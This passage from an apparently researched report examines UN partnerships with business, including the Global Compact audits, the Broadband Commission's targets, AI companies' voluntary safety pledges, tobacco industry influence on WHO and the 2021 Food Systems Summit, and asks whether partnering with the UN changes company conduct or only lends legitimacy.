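Chan and his colleagues found little sign that the partnerships had brought in new money or dealt with problems that governments had neglected, as supporters had hoped they would. At the end of the summit, the partnerships had less than $250 million in total. By 2004 the total had reached $1.02 billion, but mainly because large government programmes had been relabelled as partnerships. Business supplied about 1 per cent of the new funding. In 2006, 65 per cent of the registered partnerships were still looking for money.

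Chan concluded that the supply of funds, more than any gap in regulation, determined where partnerships appeared. Water had 75 partnerships and energy had 55, while mining had six and toxic chemicals four. The United States had pledged $970 million for water and sanitation over three years, and the European Union had offered a $700 million energy partnership. Water and energy also already had many rules and programmes.

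This evidence suggests that donor governments set the agenda more than companies did. Pattberg and Widerberg also found that international organisations and state agencies led most of the partnerships. They therefore rejected the idea that the programme as a whole had privatised governance, though it had failed to include groups that were usually left out.

Some individual partnerships did serve an industry. Four European lobby groups for makers of PVC, a plastic that releases toxic dioxins when it is made or burned, registered one called Vinyl 2010. No consumer or campaign groups took part. Its target for cutting the use of energy and raw materials applied only "where economically and ecologically warranted". When the researchers asked for the criteria, a representative told them there were none, so nobody could show that the partners had missed the target. The representative also said that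 reducing production was not a main goal.

Keeping a pledge can also help a company's business. Procter & Gamble sold 3 million sachets of PUR, a water purifier, in three years and considered it a commercial disappointment. It then began supplying the sachets through partnerships with charities and UN bodies. After the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, it sold 15 million in 48 hours. An auditor would count this as a promise kept, and people in need did receive the product. Some of the people Chan's team interviewed called it a success story. Others called it a scam, one of them partly because they believed it left some contaminants in the water.

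### What the better partnerships had in common

A few partnerships worked very well. Pattberg and Widerberg single out the Gavi Alliance, which expands immunisation, and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets forestry standards. Outsiders can count Gavi's vaccinations and the Council's certified forests.

Most of the Johannesburg partnerships lacked the basics, so few were likely to achieve much. Only 15 per cent reported having a budget plan, 23 per cent an office, 30 per cent any staff, and 5 per cent a published memorandum setting out who would do what.

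Pattberg and Widerberg list nine conditions for successful partnerships, including the right mix of partners, precise goals, steady funding, professional management, regular monitoring, and a problem on which the partners' interests already roughly align. The last condition is hard to meet in AI governance. Partners can work well together on vaccinating children because none of them loses by it, but some would lose a great deal from a limit on how quickly companies release new models.

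The list of nine conditions comes from a review of earlier research and discussions with large civil society organisations, so nobody has tested them together. Some may also result from success, since a partnership that does well attracts money and can then hire staff.

*Explaining variation in the effectiveness of transnational energy partnerships*, by Szulecki, Pattberg and Biermann, compares five of the most effective of the 46 energy partnerships in the database with five weaker ones that were still operating. According to Pattberg and Widerberg, this and related work found that full-time staff helped, and that formal organisations did better than loose networks with a secretariat borrowed from an existing body. The AI for Good Commission has borrowed its secretariat from ITU, but this may be less of a handicap than it was for the energy partnerships because ITU has staff to lend.

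### Newer partnerships on the UN's platform

The UN now runs an online platform where anybody can register a partnership or commitment towards the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that governments set for 2030. In February 2022 it had 6,936 entries, of which 1,137 were duplicates. *Multi-stakeholder partnerships for the SDGs* gives a first analysis of 473 partnerships from the platform. Of these, 267 were active, 104 appeared to have finished, and 102 showed no sign of activity beyond their entry on the platform.

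These figures measure less than the Johannesburg ones, although they look better. Entries counted as "active" if they showed any recent online activity, and the researchers had already excluded those that listed no website. A pilot study of about 1,600 entries found that only 15 per cent had ever filed a progress report, and the UN later disabled the feature for uploading these reports. The Dialogue's Partnerships Hub, which lists about 350 commitments and announcements, will be just as hard to audit unless the UN asks the people who posted them for results.

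### The UN's inspectors and the Global Compact

The Joint Inspection Unit is a small body of inspectors who review the work of the whole UN system. Two of them, Fall and Zahran (2010), spent a year examining the Global Compact for *United Nations corporate partnerships*. They interviewed more than 50 UN officials and participants and surveyed the Compact's 90 local networks, of which 43 per cent replied. They also planned to survey the Compact's members, but its office refused to share contact details, citing confidentiality and "client survey fatigue", and offered the results of its own survey instead.

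The inspectors could still read the yearly progress reports, which are public. They checked a random sample of 58 against the Compact's own guide and found that two thirds met every requirement. The Compact's website listed some unsatisfactory reports as complete and some complete reports as unsatisfactory. Companies reported best on the environment and worst on freedom of association, child labour and forced labour. The office said it didn't have the capacity to check whether any of the reports were true.

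The inspectors got even less information about complaints. The office told them it had received 73 complaints and had handled 29 of them by arranging talks between the two sides. The inspectors couldn't get detailed figures on what the complaints alleged, how they ended, or how many companies the office had removed.

The Compact's 2008 annual review reported that the UN had built the ten principles into its purchasing. Purchasing officials, however, told the inspectors that they advertised and supported the principles but did not apply them when choosing suppliers, because the rules covered only value for money, fairness, transparency and open competition. Suppliers had to commit to the principles to register, but nobody checked whether they followed them.

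Fall and Zahran concluded that the Compact had made it respectable for the UN to work with business but had been less successful in getting companies to change their policies. They wrote that there was "no way of measuring success" in companies' implementation of the principles. Their 16 recommendations included entry checks for new members, closer scrutiny of progress reports, fuller accounts and regular independent evaluations.

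The inspectors compared the Compact with UNICEF, the UN's children's agency, which had an outside firm screen about 100 companies a year for their reputation, human rights record and any lawsuits. Each rating was valid for a year. The inspectors couldn't work out the Compact's entry criteria, even after asking.

### How the UN answered

One of the UN's two quite different responses came in March 2011, when the UN Global Compact (2011) rejected the report as "deeply flawed and inaccurate" and said that the inspectors had twice ignored its corrections. It also complained that they had overlooked its surveys of thousands of companies and its expulsion of more than 2,000.

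Neither complaint is strong, because the inspectors had discussed both the surveys and the expulsions. They discounted the surveys because companies were assessing themselves, most respondents were European firms that already had social responsibility policies, and nobody had surveyed the members most likely to be critical. The expulsions were for failing to file a report, so they are not evidence of how companies behaved.

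The United Nations (2011) replied to the General Assembly that October, welcoming the report as an important study and saying many of the recommendations were already in place or on the way. It said the Compact did screen applicants, by checking a global database and then asking the local network for objections, and had turned some away. It also warned that too high a barrier might keep out organisations with a lot to contribute.

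By 2018 governments had a permanent seat on the Compact's board, which the inspectors had asked for. The main gap is that the Compact still doesn't monitor its participants' conduct.

The Compact's growth target is easier to check. At its 2010 summit, it set a target of 20,000 participants by 2020. In April 2020 it had a little over 10,000 companies. Charities, universities and other non-business members also count as participants, but the Compact would have needed almost as many of them as companies to reach its target.

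A second inspection, in 2017, looked at how the whole UN system works with companies. It was less of an audit, since the inspector, Petru Dumitriu, mainly wanted to make partnerships easier to set up and longer-lasting. According to IISD's summary, *UN System Heads Consider Approach to Private Sector Partnerships* (2018), the report described a shift in background checks on companies from "do not harm" to "do good".

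Two of Dumitriu's 12 recommendations would have made later audits easier. They called for a shared database on the profiles and performance of companies that work with the UN, and a minimum set of background checks for every UN body. In its reply, the United Nations (2018) accepted the minimum checks, provided that each body could also keep its own system. It only partially supported the database, and acknowledged that earlier attempts to share such information had failed because UN bodies had reasons to compete for partners. It also acknowledged that some UN bodies refuse to work with certain companies or industries that others accept. A company that one agency has turned down may therefore be able to work with another.

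### The Broadband Commission's targets

The closest precedent for the AI for Good Commission is its model, the Broadband Commission, which promotes internet access. In 2011 the Broadband Commission announced targets for 2015, which can be compared with the estimates ITU published in 2015.

| Target for 2015 | ITU's estimate for 2015 |
|---|---|
| 60 per cent of the world's people online | 43 per cent |
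| 50 per cent of people in developing countries online | 35 per cent |
| 15 per cent of people in the least developed countries online | Just under 10 per cent |
| 40 per cent of households in developing countries with internet access | 34 per cent |

The Commission missed all four of its 2015 targets. They were ambitious, because about a third of the world was online in 2011 and reaching 60 per cent by 2015 would have required growth more than twice as fast as what followed. In 2018 the Commission set new targets for 2025, including getting 75 per cent of the world's population online. ITU estimated that about 6 billion people, roughly three quarters of the world, were online in 2025, so that target was met or very nearly met.

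The first result does not show that the Commission failed, nor the second that it succeeded. Phone companies, not the Commission, build and pay for networks, and they had good reason to keep building whether or not their chief executives sat on a UN panel. Smartphones also became cheaper, and the pandemic pushed schools, offices and shops online. Because the targets covered the whole world, there is no group of countries outside the Commission's reach to compare with.

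The Commission urged every country to adopt a national broadband plan, so its most plausible effect was on governments. Many countries adopted plans, but crediting the Commission would require evidence from inside a ministry that its advice prompted the plan or changed its contents.

The Broadband Commission had one advantage that the AI Commission lacks, which is that ITU was already counting internet users, so anyone could see whether a target had been met. No comparable yearly count exists for trust in AI or responsible innovation, the aims that ITU gives for the new body. Auditors will be able to check any promises its members make to train a certain number of people or connect a certain number of schools, but if members promise to support trustworthy AI, auditors will be in the same position as the researchers who asked about Vinyl 2010.

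### Company pledges on AI

Companies have already made promises on AI to governments and UN bodies. In February 2024, at a UNESCO forum in Slovenia, eight companies and industry bodies, including Microsoft, Salesforce, Lenovo and Mastercard, signed an agreement on AI ethics. They promised to apply the principles of UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence when designing and using AI, and to look for harmful effects and act on them. These aims are worthwhile but about as hard to audit as the Global Compact's ten principles, because almost any company with an ethics team could say that it complied.

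Companies made more precise promises at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed at first and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess severe risks from its most advanced models and what level of risk it would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

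METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published frameworks in early 2025. Several of them, including Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs in roughly the ten days before the Paris summit, which suggests that the deadline mattered. Governments had set a date, and because the list of signatories was public, anyone could see who hadn't published. Even so, many of the 20 signatories missed the deadline and faced few consequences.

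Publishing a framework is the easy part of the promise, as the shirking condition would predict. The scorecards mostly don't test whether a company would hold back a model, which is harder.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues examined earlier promises that companies made to the American government in 2023. They broke eight commitments down into indicators and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. The average there was 17 per cent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

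A company could score zero in that study because its security was poor or because it kept good security measures private, which is sometimes sensible. The scores therefore measure openness better than conduct, and they probably overrate companies that publish a lot. Studies of the Global Compact that rely on members' own reports have the same weakness.

For the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, a panel of outside experts grades companies' safety practices using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, the highest grade among eight companies was a C+. Experts can consider things that a checklist misses, but their grades are harder for others to reproduce. The institute also has strong views about how fast companies should develop AI.

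Outside pressure sometimes leads companies to keep a promise late. Google had promised to publish safety reports when it released significant new models. In March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without one, saying that the release was experimental. After several weeks of criticism in the press, it published a short report, which critics said contained too little. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

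Since then, some of what companies promised in Seoul has become a legal requirement. The European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models began to apply in August 2025, and a California law has required the largest developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. A framework published in 2024 or early 2025 is therefore some evidence that a voluntary pledge can work, but one published or updated in 2026 may only show that the company was obeying the law.

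## Did the UN name lend companies legitimacy

A company gains from the UN's name only if people believe the name means something. Researchers have looked for that belief among investors, campaigners, the general public and companies choosing suppliers. Most of the evidence concerns the Global Compact.

### Investors

An event study measures how a company's share price reacts to a piece of news. The researcher estimates how far the price would have moved that day without the news, given the rest of the market, and subtracts this from the actual movement. If the market rises 1 per cent and a company's shares usually move 1.5 times as much as the market, the researcher expects them to rise 1.5 per cent. If they rise 2 per cent, the researcher attributes the other 0.5 percentage points to the news. Researchers average over many companies because other events may have affected any one company's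 shares that day.

*Glass Houses?* (Janney, Dess and Forlani, 2009) studied 175 multinational companies that announced they were joining the Compact. Investors reacted well to announcements by European companies and badly to those by American ones. They also reacted badly when a member failed to complete its yearly progress report.

Shares did not rise on both sides of the Atlantic, which suggests that investors in some places did not see membership as a sign of profitable good conduct. American investors may have seen the pledge as a cost, or as a promise that somebody could later hold against the company. Joining was also rarer in the United States, so the news was probably more surprising there.

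Even the European gain is hard to interpret. Investors would bid up a company's shares if they expected it to have fewer scandals, but also if they expected it to win customers with the UN's name without changing anything. The reaction to missed reports suggests that investors noticed when a member broke the one rule the Compact enforces, but they could instead have been reacting to other troubles that caused the company to miss the deadline.

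Investors care about some of the conduct that the Compact's principles cover. *Violating United Nations Global Compact Principles* (2016) used the ten principles to classify bad news about listed companies between 2009 and 2015. Share prices fell significantly on the day of the news, and the loss was permanent for pollution, bribery and complicity in abuses, which tend to have heavier legal and economic consequences. These results don't show that the loss is any different for companies that have signed the Compact.

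An event study of the AI for Good Global Commission would probably fail to isolate any effect on companies' share prices. Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft are publicly traded and each has an executive on the Commission, but ITU launched it with dozens of members at once, so any effect would be mixed up with whatever else moved technology shares that day. A seat on a UN commission is also a small matter for companies of that size.

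### Companies choosing suppliers

A clothing brand that buys from hundreds of factories can't inspect them all, so it may be tempted to rely on Compact membership instead. *Using the Threat of Scrutiny to Make Weak Voluntary Programs a Clearer Signal* (Kayser, Toffel and Maxwell, 2013) examines when that would be reasonable. It argues that joining attracts scrutiny from campaigners looking for hypocrisy, so companies with something to hide have a reason to stay out. If enough of them do, buyers can infer something about a company from its membership.

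They tested this on 2,019 listed companies in 41 countries, 109 of which joined the Compact between 2004 and 2008. Their data came from Trucost, a firm that sells environmental profiles of companies to investors. Trucost had identified which environmental indicators mattered in each industry, such as water use or sulphur dioxide emissions, and estimated how much damage each one represented.

This let the researchers measure selective disclosure, which they call greenwash. Suppose a chemical company publishes figures for eight of its ten relevant indicators, so it looks 80 per cent open. If the two it leaves out, greenhouse gases and toxic waste, account for 70 per cent of the damage it does, the published figures cover only 30 per cent of that damage. Its greenwash score is 0.8 minus 0.3, or 0.5.

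In an average year, 1.73 per cent of the companies in the sample joined the Compact. A 10 per cent increase in how fully a company reported went with a rise in that rate to 2.03 per cent. Selective companies were less likely to join, and the rate was 1.19 per cent for those one standard deviation more selective than average.

The deterrent was stronger for smaller companies, which campaigners had not yet examined closely, and in countries with strict financial reporting standards, though the second result weakened in one of the checks. In countries with very weak standards, selective companies were about as likely to join as others. A buyer could therefore learn something from the membership of a small supplier in a strictly regulated country, but almost nothing from that of a supplier in a lax one, where buyers often need the most help.

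Even at its average strength, the signal is weak. In a year, 173 of every 10,000 average companies would join, compared with 119 of every 10,000 companies that are one standard deviation more selective. If a buyer's possible suppliers were split evenly between the two groups, learning that a supplier had joined would raise the buyer's confidence that it was average from 50 per cent to about 59.

Openness is also different from good conduct, and companies that did more environmental damage were more likely to join. Kayser and colleagues think a buyer can still benefit, because it can judge the risk of dealing with a polluter that publishes its figures. But they measured openness only on the environment, so their results may not hold for labour or corruption. They also left out service industries, including software, computer services and internet companies, the ones closest to AI. They did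 not observe any buyers, so they can say when a buyer would be right to rely on membership, but not whether any buyer did.

### Campaigners and unions

Thrall argues that Compact members are more willing than non-members to answer accusations because citing the UN makes a reply less risky, an effect he calls legitimacy by affiliation. Most of the accusations in those data were obscure, so a public reply spread them to people who would otherwise never have heard of them.

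Companies' letters offer some support for this. In 2007 the Danish shipping company Maersk ignored a request to respond to labour groups, which wanted it to disown a business lobby's opposition to a Chinese labour law. It joined the Compact in 2009. The next year a transport workers' federation alleged that a Maersk contractor's workers had assaulted union dockworkers in Mumbai. Maersk replied, ending its letter with a paragraph about its membership. But it might have replied anyway, because the alleged violence involved its own contractor's workers.

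The Dutch bank ING replied to accusations both before and after it joined the Compact in December 2006. Its reply in January 2006 was a single sentence saying it had accepted an invitation to discuss a critical report. In 2014, answering an Amnesty International report on mining, ING mentioned the Compact in its first sentence, denied funding the specific projects linked to abuses, and explained how it screened loans.

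The British security company G4S always replied, but its letters changed. In 2012, after joining the Compact, it defended its work in the occupied West Bank partly by reprinting an article from the Danish UN Association that welcomed the company's membership. Thrall points out that the association, despite its name, is not affiliated with the United Nations.

Members may reply more for other reasons. They may have learned openness from other members, as the Compact's founders intended. Thrall thinks this is unlikely to be the main reason, because members reply more from their first year, before they have had much time to learn. Reformers inside a company might also have pushed it both to join and to reply. To account for this, Thrall used earlier membership rates in a company's home country and industry to predict whether it would join, much as Berliner and Prakash had done, and members still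 replied more.

That check does not compare each company's behavior as a member with its own behavior as a non-member. An earlier draft, *Public-Private Governance Initiatives and Corporate Responsiveness* (Thrall 2020), tried that comparison with the same method, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The published version leaves the comparison out because the predictors were too weak to support it. Thrall's main estimate does compare companies with themselves, but the draft reported that only 39 of the 420 companies in the data had received requests both as members and as non-members, so the estimate depends heavily on those 39.

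Thrall argues that the replies count against bluewashing, and this is right about a company that wants to hide. Replying can also lead to more than a company intended. In 2005 the jeweller Tiffany replied to a complaint about gems from Burma by saying it would keep importing them because this was legal. Campaign groups noticed the reply, and two days later Tiffany announced that it would stop.

But a company can also bluewash in its reply. When G4S reprinted praise for its membership, it was using the UN's name to look responsible, whether or not its conduct was improving. The replies show that companies thought the name would help them, but not whether it persuaded anybody, because Thrall's data include what companies wrote and not what campaigners thought of it.

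Campaign groups seem to have been hard to persuade. SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinationals, ran a blog called Global Compact Critics to expose members it thought insincere. Berliner and Prakash found in an earlier study that fewer companies join the Compact in countries with more campaign groups and other non-governmental organisations, which they attributed to the groups' low opinion of the programme. Kayser and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted all such organisations together.

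### The public

There is much less research on what the public thinks. Koliev and Bäckstrand (2024) wrote in *The Public Legitimacy of Multistakeholder Partnerships in Global Environmental Governance* that knowledge of how the public sees environmental partnerships was "very limited". Verhaegen, Ecker-Ehrhardt and Quack wrote in *The role of nonstate actors for the legitimacy of global governance institutions* that nobody had systematically studied whether citizens want companies, campaigners and other non-state groups to take part in global bodies.

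Work on national partnerships suggests that legitimacy can also pass from the company to the public body. Sievert, Pinz and Helmig (2025), in *Legitimacy by Association?*, ran two survey experiments on public-private partnerships with 2,510 German citizens. People's opinion of the private partner influenced how appropriate and legitimate they found the public organisation. The partnership's results mattered too, and the researchers warn that a poorly regarded partner could reduce support for a public body, mainly when the partnership is failing.

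Researchers cannot randomly assign people's existing opinions of a company, so part of this link may come from trusting people who think well of every organisation. But if the effect is real and extends to the UN, partnering with a distrusted company may not only improve the company's reputation, as the word "bluewashing" implies, but also damage the UN's.

*When is collaborative governance legitimate?*, from the Spanish business school Esade, describes another experiment, which tested what makes people accept projects that public bodies run with outside groups. Evidence of good performance mattered most. Including all the groups with a stake came second, and it mattered more to people who distrusted government.

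Neither experiment was about the UN, but both suggest that business participation probably does not always affect trust in the same way. The AI forums have produced few results so far, so people may judge them mostly by who takes part. That would make the absence of civil society from the Commission more damaging than it would be for a body with a long record of success.

Researchers could test this directly and fairly cheaply by showing some people a description of an AI company and others the same description with a line saying that its chief executive sits on a UN commission. They could then show a separate group descriptions of the commission with and without company members. The first comparison would measure how much legitimacy the company gains, and the second how much the UN gains or loses.

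### What companies said in 2026

*Tech at the Table* (2026), a report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, surveyed 32 private-sector actors for their views on international AI governance. It found that engagement was uneven, that companies faced fragmented requirements, and that it was hard to turn outside expectations into internal practice.

They also found that a plurality of respondents thought stronger mandatory accountability would improve outcomes, both for their own organisations and for the public. This is surprising if companies want only the UN's name, since they would then have no reason to welcome duties that come with penalties.

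The survey is too small to show much about companies in general. A plurality is the most common answer, which can be well under half. If 40 per cent of 32 randomly chosen companies gave the same answer, the true share among all companies could plausibly be from 23 to 57 per cent. Companies that answer a research centre's questions about AI governance are also probably more interested in the subject than most. The Center on International Cooperation says the sample can't establish the position of the private sector as a whole.

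Respondents also had an incentive to sound agreeable. A company could tell a university centre that it supported accountability without committing itself to anything, and could still lobby against a bill that would require it. The joint business statement to the first Dialogue, which companies' representatives wrote for governments, asked for flexible rules and market-driven standards.

Still, some of the answers may be sincere, because a company could want mandatory accountability out of self-interest, without caring much about the public. A company that already pays for careful testing is at a disadvantage against rivals that skip it, and a legal duty to test would make those rivals pay too. One set of binding rules might also be cheaper to follow than many overlapping voluntary ones.

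### Believing a false signal

All of these studies measure belief, or behaviour that depends on it, and people can believe a false signal. Kayser and colleagues report that Georg Kell, while running the Compact, said he believed 85 per cent of its participants were not truly committed to improving. If he was right, and European investors had bid up the shares of new members because they expected better conduct, most of those investors would have been wrong, but the event study would have found the same gain. Companies would also have kept citing the Compact in their letters, because the name is useful as long as readers don't know which members are committed.

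A researcher could distinguish successful bluewashing from real improvement by following the same companies for longer and checking whether those whose shares rose most when they joined went on to have fewer reported incidents of harm. Without such a measure of conduct, a rise in a company's reputation is equally consistent with either.

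## Case histories of industry shaping UN work

Case histories follow particular people, payments and texts over several years, so unlike share prices and surveys, they can show how a company gets a UN body to change what it works on. They are a poor guide to how often this happens, since researchers mostly write up scandals and rare successes. Tobacco is the best-known scandal and the ozone treaty the best-known success. The 2021 UN Food Systems Summit is harder to judge.

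### Tobacco companies and the World Health Organization

In 1999 Gro Harlem Brundtland, the head of the UN's World Health Organization (WHO), received an internal report suggesting that tobacco companies had tried to weaken its work against smoking. WHO was then preparing the first international treaty on tobacco control. Brundtland appointed a committee of four to investigate, led by Thomas Zeltner, the director of Switzerland's public health office. Zeltner also sat on WHO's executive board, so the committee was not fully independent of WHO. WHO published the committee's findings as *Tobacco Company Strategies to Undermine Tobacco Control Activities* (2000).

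Lawsuits in the United States had forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal files. From January to June 2000, the committee's staff searched these files online and at depositories in Minneapolis and in Guildford, England. They found more than 700 relevant documents and interviewed about a dozen people to help interpret them.

In November 1988, senior executives of Philip Morris met in Boca Raton, Florida, and drew up a plan listing 26 threats to the industry, with WHO's tobacco programme first. A company document from January 1989 outlined a plan to "contain, neutralize, [and] reorient" that programme. Tobacco companies tried to change what WHO spent its time and money on, mostly through other people, and seldom argued with WHO about whether smoking was harmful.

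The International Tobacco Growers' Association claimed to speak for local growers, but tobacco companies funded it and directed its work. A British American Tobacco (BAT) document from 1988 described it as a "front for our third world lobby activities at WHO". The association told delegates from developing countries that smoking was a rich country's worry and that tobacco control would deprive them of a cash crop. In 1992 WHO's governing assembly passed a resolution that led to a UN "focal point" on tobacco, where the companies expected their economic arguments to be received more favorably. They celebrated, but the office closed before it had achieved much.

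The argument worked partly because it had some truth. Malawi and Zimbabwe did depend on tobacco, and the committee itself advised WHO to address the economic worries of countries like them. A delegate who repeated the industry's case may have believed it, which makes it hard to separate a government's own interest from the companies' influence.

The companies also paid experts who appeared to be independent. Paul Dietrich, an American lawyer, wrote newspaper articles that attacked WHO's priorities and never mentioned a link to tobacco. In 1990 Dietrich joined a committee of WHO's regional office for the Americas. BAT's files include bills from Dietrich for a monthly fee, dated to part of that period, and according to a BAT document from 1991, Dietrich persuaded the office to drop tobacco from its priorities for the year. Dietrich denied taking money from the industry, and an official of the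 regional office denied that Dietrich had any influence on its tobacco policy.

Gaston Vettorazzi's case bore more directly on a formal UN decision. After retiring as a WHO pesticide official, Vettorazzi went to work for a tobacco industry research body that wanted to keep a group of fungicides in use. Vettorazzi reviewed the fungicides for this body and sent the reviews to a joint panel of WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) without disclosing who had paid for them. WHO staff then asked Vettorazzi to serve as a temporary adviser to the panel. WHO didn't know that the industry body paid Vettorazzi nearly $100,000 over two years for this work. In 1993 the panel set a safe level for the fungicides that agreed with Vettorazzi's reviews but not with the conclusions of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

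Zeltner's committee could not tell whether Vettorazzi had changed the panel's result, because the panel kept poor records of how it reached decisions. The committee noted that WHO was short of money, which gave staff a reason not to ask who funded the help they received for free.

A 1989 Philip Morris document also proposed looking for ways to contain the private funding of WHO's tobacco programme. Around 1991 the programme received about $80,000 a year from WHO's regular budget and relied on a Japanese foundation for most of the rest of its money. In 1993 it learned that the foundation's contribution, $600,000 every two years, would be halved, and in 1995 it lost the rest. The money went to WHO's work on leprosy instead. The committee found no evidence that a tobacco company was responsible for the cuts, though they look suspicious and many of the files that might have settled the matter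 no longer existed.

The companies also saw donations as a way to gain influence within WHO. In 1971 Philip Morris considered paying for a WHO vaccine programme in Guatemala, which an internal document called an "opportunity to penetrate the bureaucratic structure of WHO". BAT later contributed to a WHO food hygiene programme, hoping to join health debates from inside the organisation and to "moderate" restrictions on smoking. Neither programme concerned tobacco, so outsiders would probably not have noticed a conflict of interest.

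### What internal documents can prove

Internal documents are the strongest evidence of intent because they were written for colleagues, with no expectation that anyone else would read them. A memo asking for a budget to weaken WHO's programme is harder to explain away than a public statement that the company wants to work with WHO, which may be sincere or advertising. The memo also dates from the time of the decision, before anyone needed an excuse.

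Internal company documents can also reveal the purpose of conduct that looks harmless. According to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*, a 1989 planning document for a large British-based tobacco company showed that the industry knew its voluntary agreements on marketing and pack labels did not work. It promoted them anyway to head off binding rules and to gain credibility with governments and access to them. Programmes to discourage young people from smoking, often run with governments, had a similar purpose. An audit of these promises would have found that they failed, but not that the companies had expected them to.

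The tobacco companies' documents are weaker evidence of results. A consultant has reason to exaggerate to keep a fee, and a manager may do so to impress a superior. Zeltner's committee warned that a company might take credit for an opinion an official already held, but it took the documents largely at face value. The files also came from lawsuits about the companies' conduct in the United States, and most of them date from before 1995.

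The committee concluded that some of the methods had worked and some had not, and that in other cases it couldn't tell. One campaign with mixed results targeted a study by WHO's cancer research agency of whether secondhand smoke causes lung cancer. From 1993 the companies spent millions of dollars trying to delay the study, befriend its scientists and influence its conclusions. They got hold of confidential information, but the committee found no sign that they had altered the analysis. They were much more successful with journalists, and when the study came out in 1998, newspapers around the world wrongly reported that it had found no increased risk.

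Philip Morris and BAT rejected the findings, saying that the committee had misrepresented past activities and that they now hoped to work constructively with WHO (Northern Nevada Business Weekly, *U.N. study denounces tobacco industry campaign against smoking curbs*). Governments nevertheless wrote protection from the industry into the tobacco treaty they adopted in 2003. Ngo (2013), in *Author Cites Persistent Tobacco Industry Attempts To Influence WHO*, reported Zeltner's view that little had changed since the inquiry.

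The tobacco industry's partners sometimes came from other industries. In 2001, WHO alleged that tobacco companies had helped to pay for a symposium on smoking at the International Life Sciences Institute, a scientific body that the food and drinks industry partly funds (*WHO says tobacco industry “used” institute to undermine its policies*, 2001). Food companies later took part much more openly in a UN meeting.

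### The 2021 UN Food Systems Summit

In October 2019 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, announced a 2021 summit on food systems, meaning the whole chain of growing, processing, selling and eating food. Earlier food summits had been meetings of governments, usually organised with the FAO in Rome. The UN Secretariat in New York ran this one, and companies, charities and scientists could take part alongside governments.

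Critics trace the Summit to an agreement that the UN had made four months earlier with the World Economic Forum, which runs the yearly Davos meeting and is funded by large companies. The agreement covered development finance, climate change, health, digital cooperation, gender equality, and education (World Economic Forum, 2019). In a letter published by the Transnational Institute, more than 400 organisations asked Guterres to end the agreement because they thought it formalised corporate capture of the UN.

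Food isn't one of the agreement's six areas, so the agreement doesn't explain the Summit. There is better evidence that the Forum helped plan it. The International Planning Committee for Food Sovereignty (2020), a network of small farmers, fishers and their allies, wrote to Guterres that a 2019 concept note had given the Forum a role in organising the Summit. Canfield, Duncan and Claeys (2021), in *Reconfiguring Food Systems Governance*, go further and call the Summit the "direct result" of the agreement. They may be right, but a role in organising the Summit doesn't show that the Forum proposed it or chose its themes.

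According to Canfield and colleagues, the UN's deputy head selected the Summit's leaders, who could then choose the themes, frame the issues, design the process, hire staff and invite experts. The most important was Agnes Kalibata, a former agriculture minister of Rwanda. She was also president of the Alliance for a Green Revolution in Africa (AGRA), which promotes commercial seeds and fertiliser and gets much of its money from the Gates Foundation. Joachim von Braun, who headed the scientific committee, also co-chaired an AGRA committee.

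The UN's announcement of Kalibata's appointment as special envoy, *Ms. Agnes Kalibata of Rwanda*, openly presented her AGRA post as a qualification. In the Oakland Institute's *Call to Revoke AGRA's Agnes Kalibata as Special Envoy* (2020), 176 organisations from 83 countries urged Guterres to cancel the appointment. Her supporters responded the next month in *Reaffirming our Faith in a Leader* (2020), pointing to a remarkable improvement in farming in Rwanda.

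Both letters could be accurate. Kalibata may have been very well qualified and also have seen hunger mainly as a problem of low yields that commercial seeds and fertiliser could solve. Disclosure would have exposed Vettorazzi's arrangement, which depended on secrecy, but it did little to address the objections to Kalibata, whose critics opposed a known point of view that would shape the Summit from the start.

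### Who was in the room

*Trust and responsibility in food systems transformation* (Yates, Gillespie and colleagues, 2021) examined companies' role in the UN Food Systems Summit process. No multinational had a representative among the formal leaders of the Summit's five working themes, called action tracks. Companies instead took part through a Private Sector Guiding Group. It was led by the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, an association of large companies whose members included many food multinationals and Philip Morris. Nestlé and PepsiCo were invited to speak at several sessions.

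Yates and colleagues couldn't establish how much influence the companies had on decisions, because the organisers published little about how they chose track leaders or ranked proposals. They also thought the Summit's rules for participants were weak, since these asked for respect and recognition of complexity but left out the "do no harm" principle that other UN processes use.

Small farmers' and indigenous peoples' groups already had a place at the UN in the Committee on World Food Security in Rome, where governments make the decisions but civil society and business each organise their own delegation. The organisers of the UN Food Systems Summit bypassed this committee. Many of the groups, which were the Summit's best-organised critics, boycotted it and held their own events in July 2021. They complained that business interests dominated the process, that it was unclear who was accountable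 for decisions, and that the organisers had used the movements' language without sharing their aims.

The groups that boycotted the Summit avoided lending it their good name, but they also left the discussion to people they disagreed with. A researcher who finds that the Summit neglected small farmers' proposals can't easily tell how much of that was due to the organisers' choices and how much to the farmers' absence.

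Kalibata (2021) defended the Summit as a "people's summit" in *Global food systems can only be truly transformed with a people's summit*, arguing that food systems would change only if people everywhere shared platforms and ideas. Thousands of people joined the consultations, including many who had never attended a UN meeting. But Yates and colleagues say the Summit's leaders were largely silent on the complaints about conflicts of interest and unclear rules.

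A stronger defence came from outside the Summit. Fanzo, Shawar and Shiffman (2022), in *Managing Differences Among Pro-nutrition Actors on Corporate Engagement*, argue that people who work on nutrition will not agree about engaging with companies any time soon. They recommend partnering with industry where possible and challenging it where necessary. On this view, a summit that excluded the firms that process and sell much of the world's food would have been easy for them to ignore.

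### What the Summit left out and what it produced

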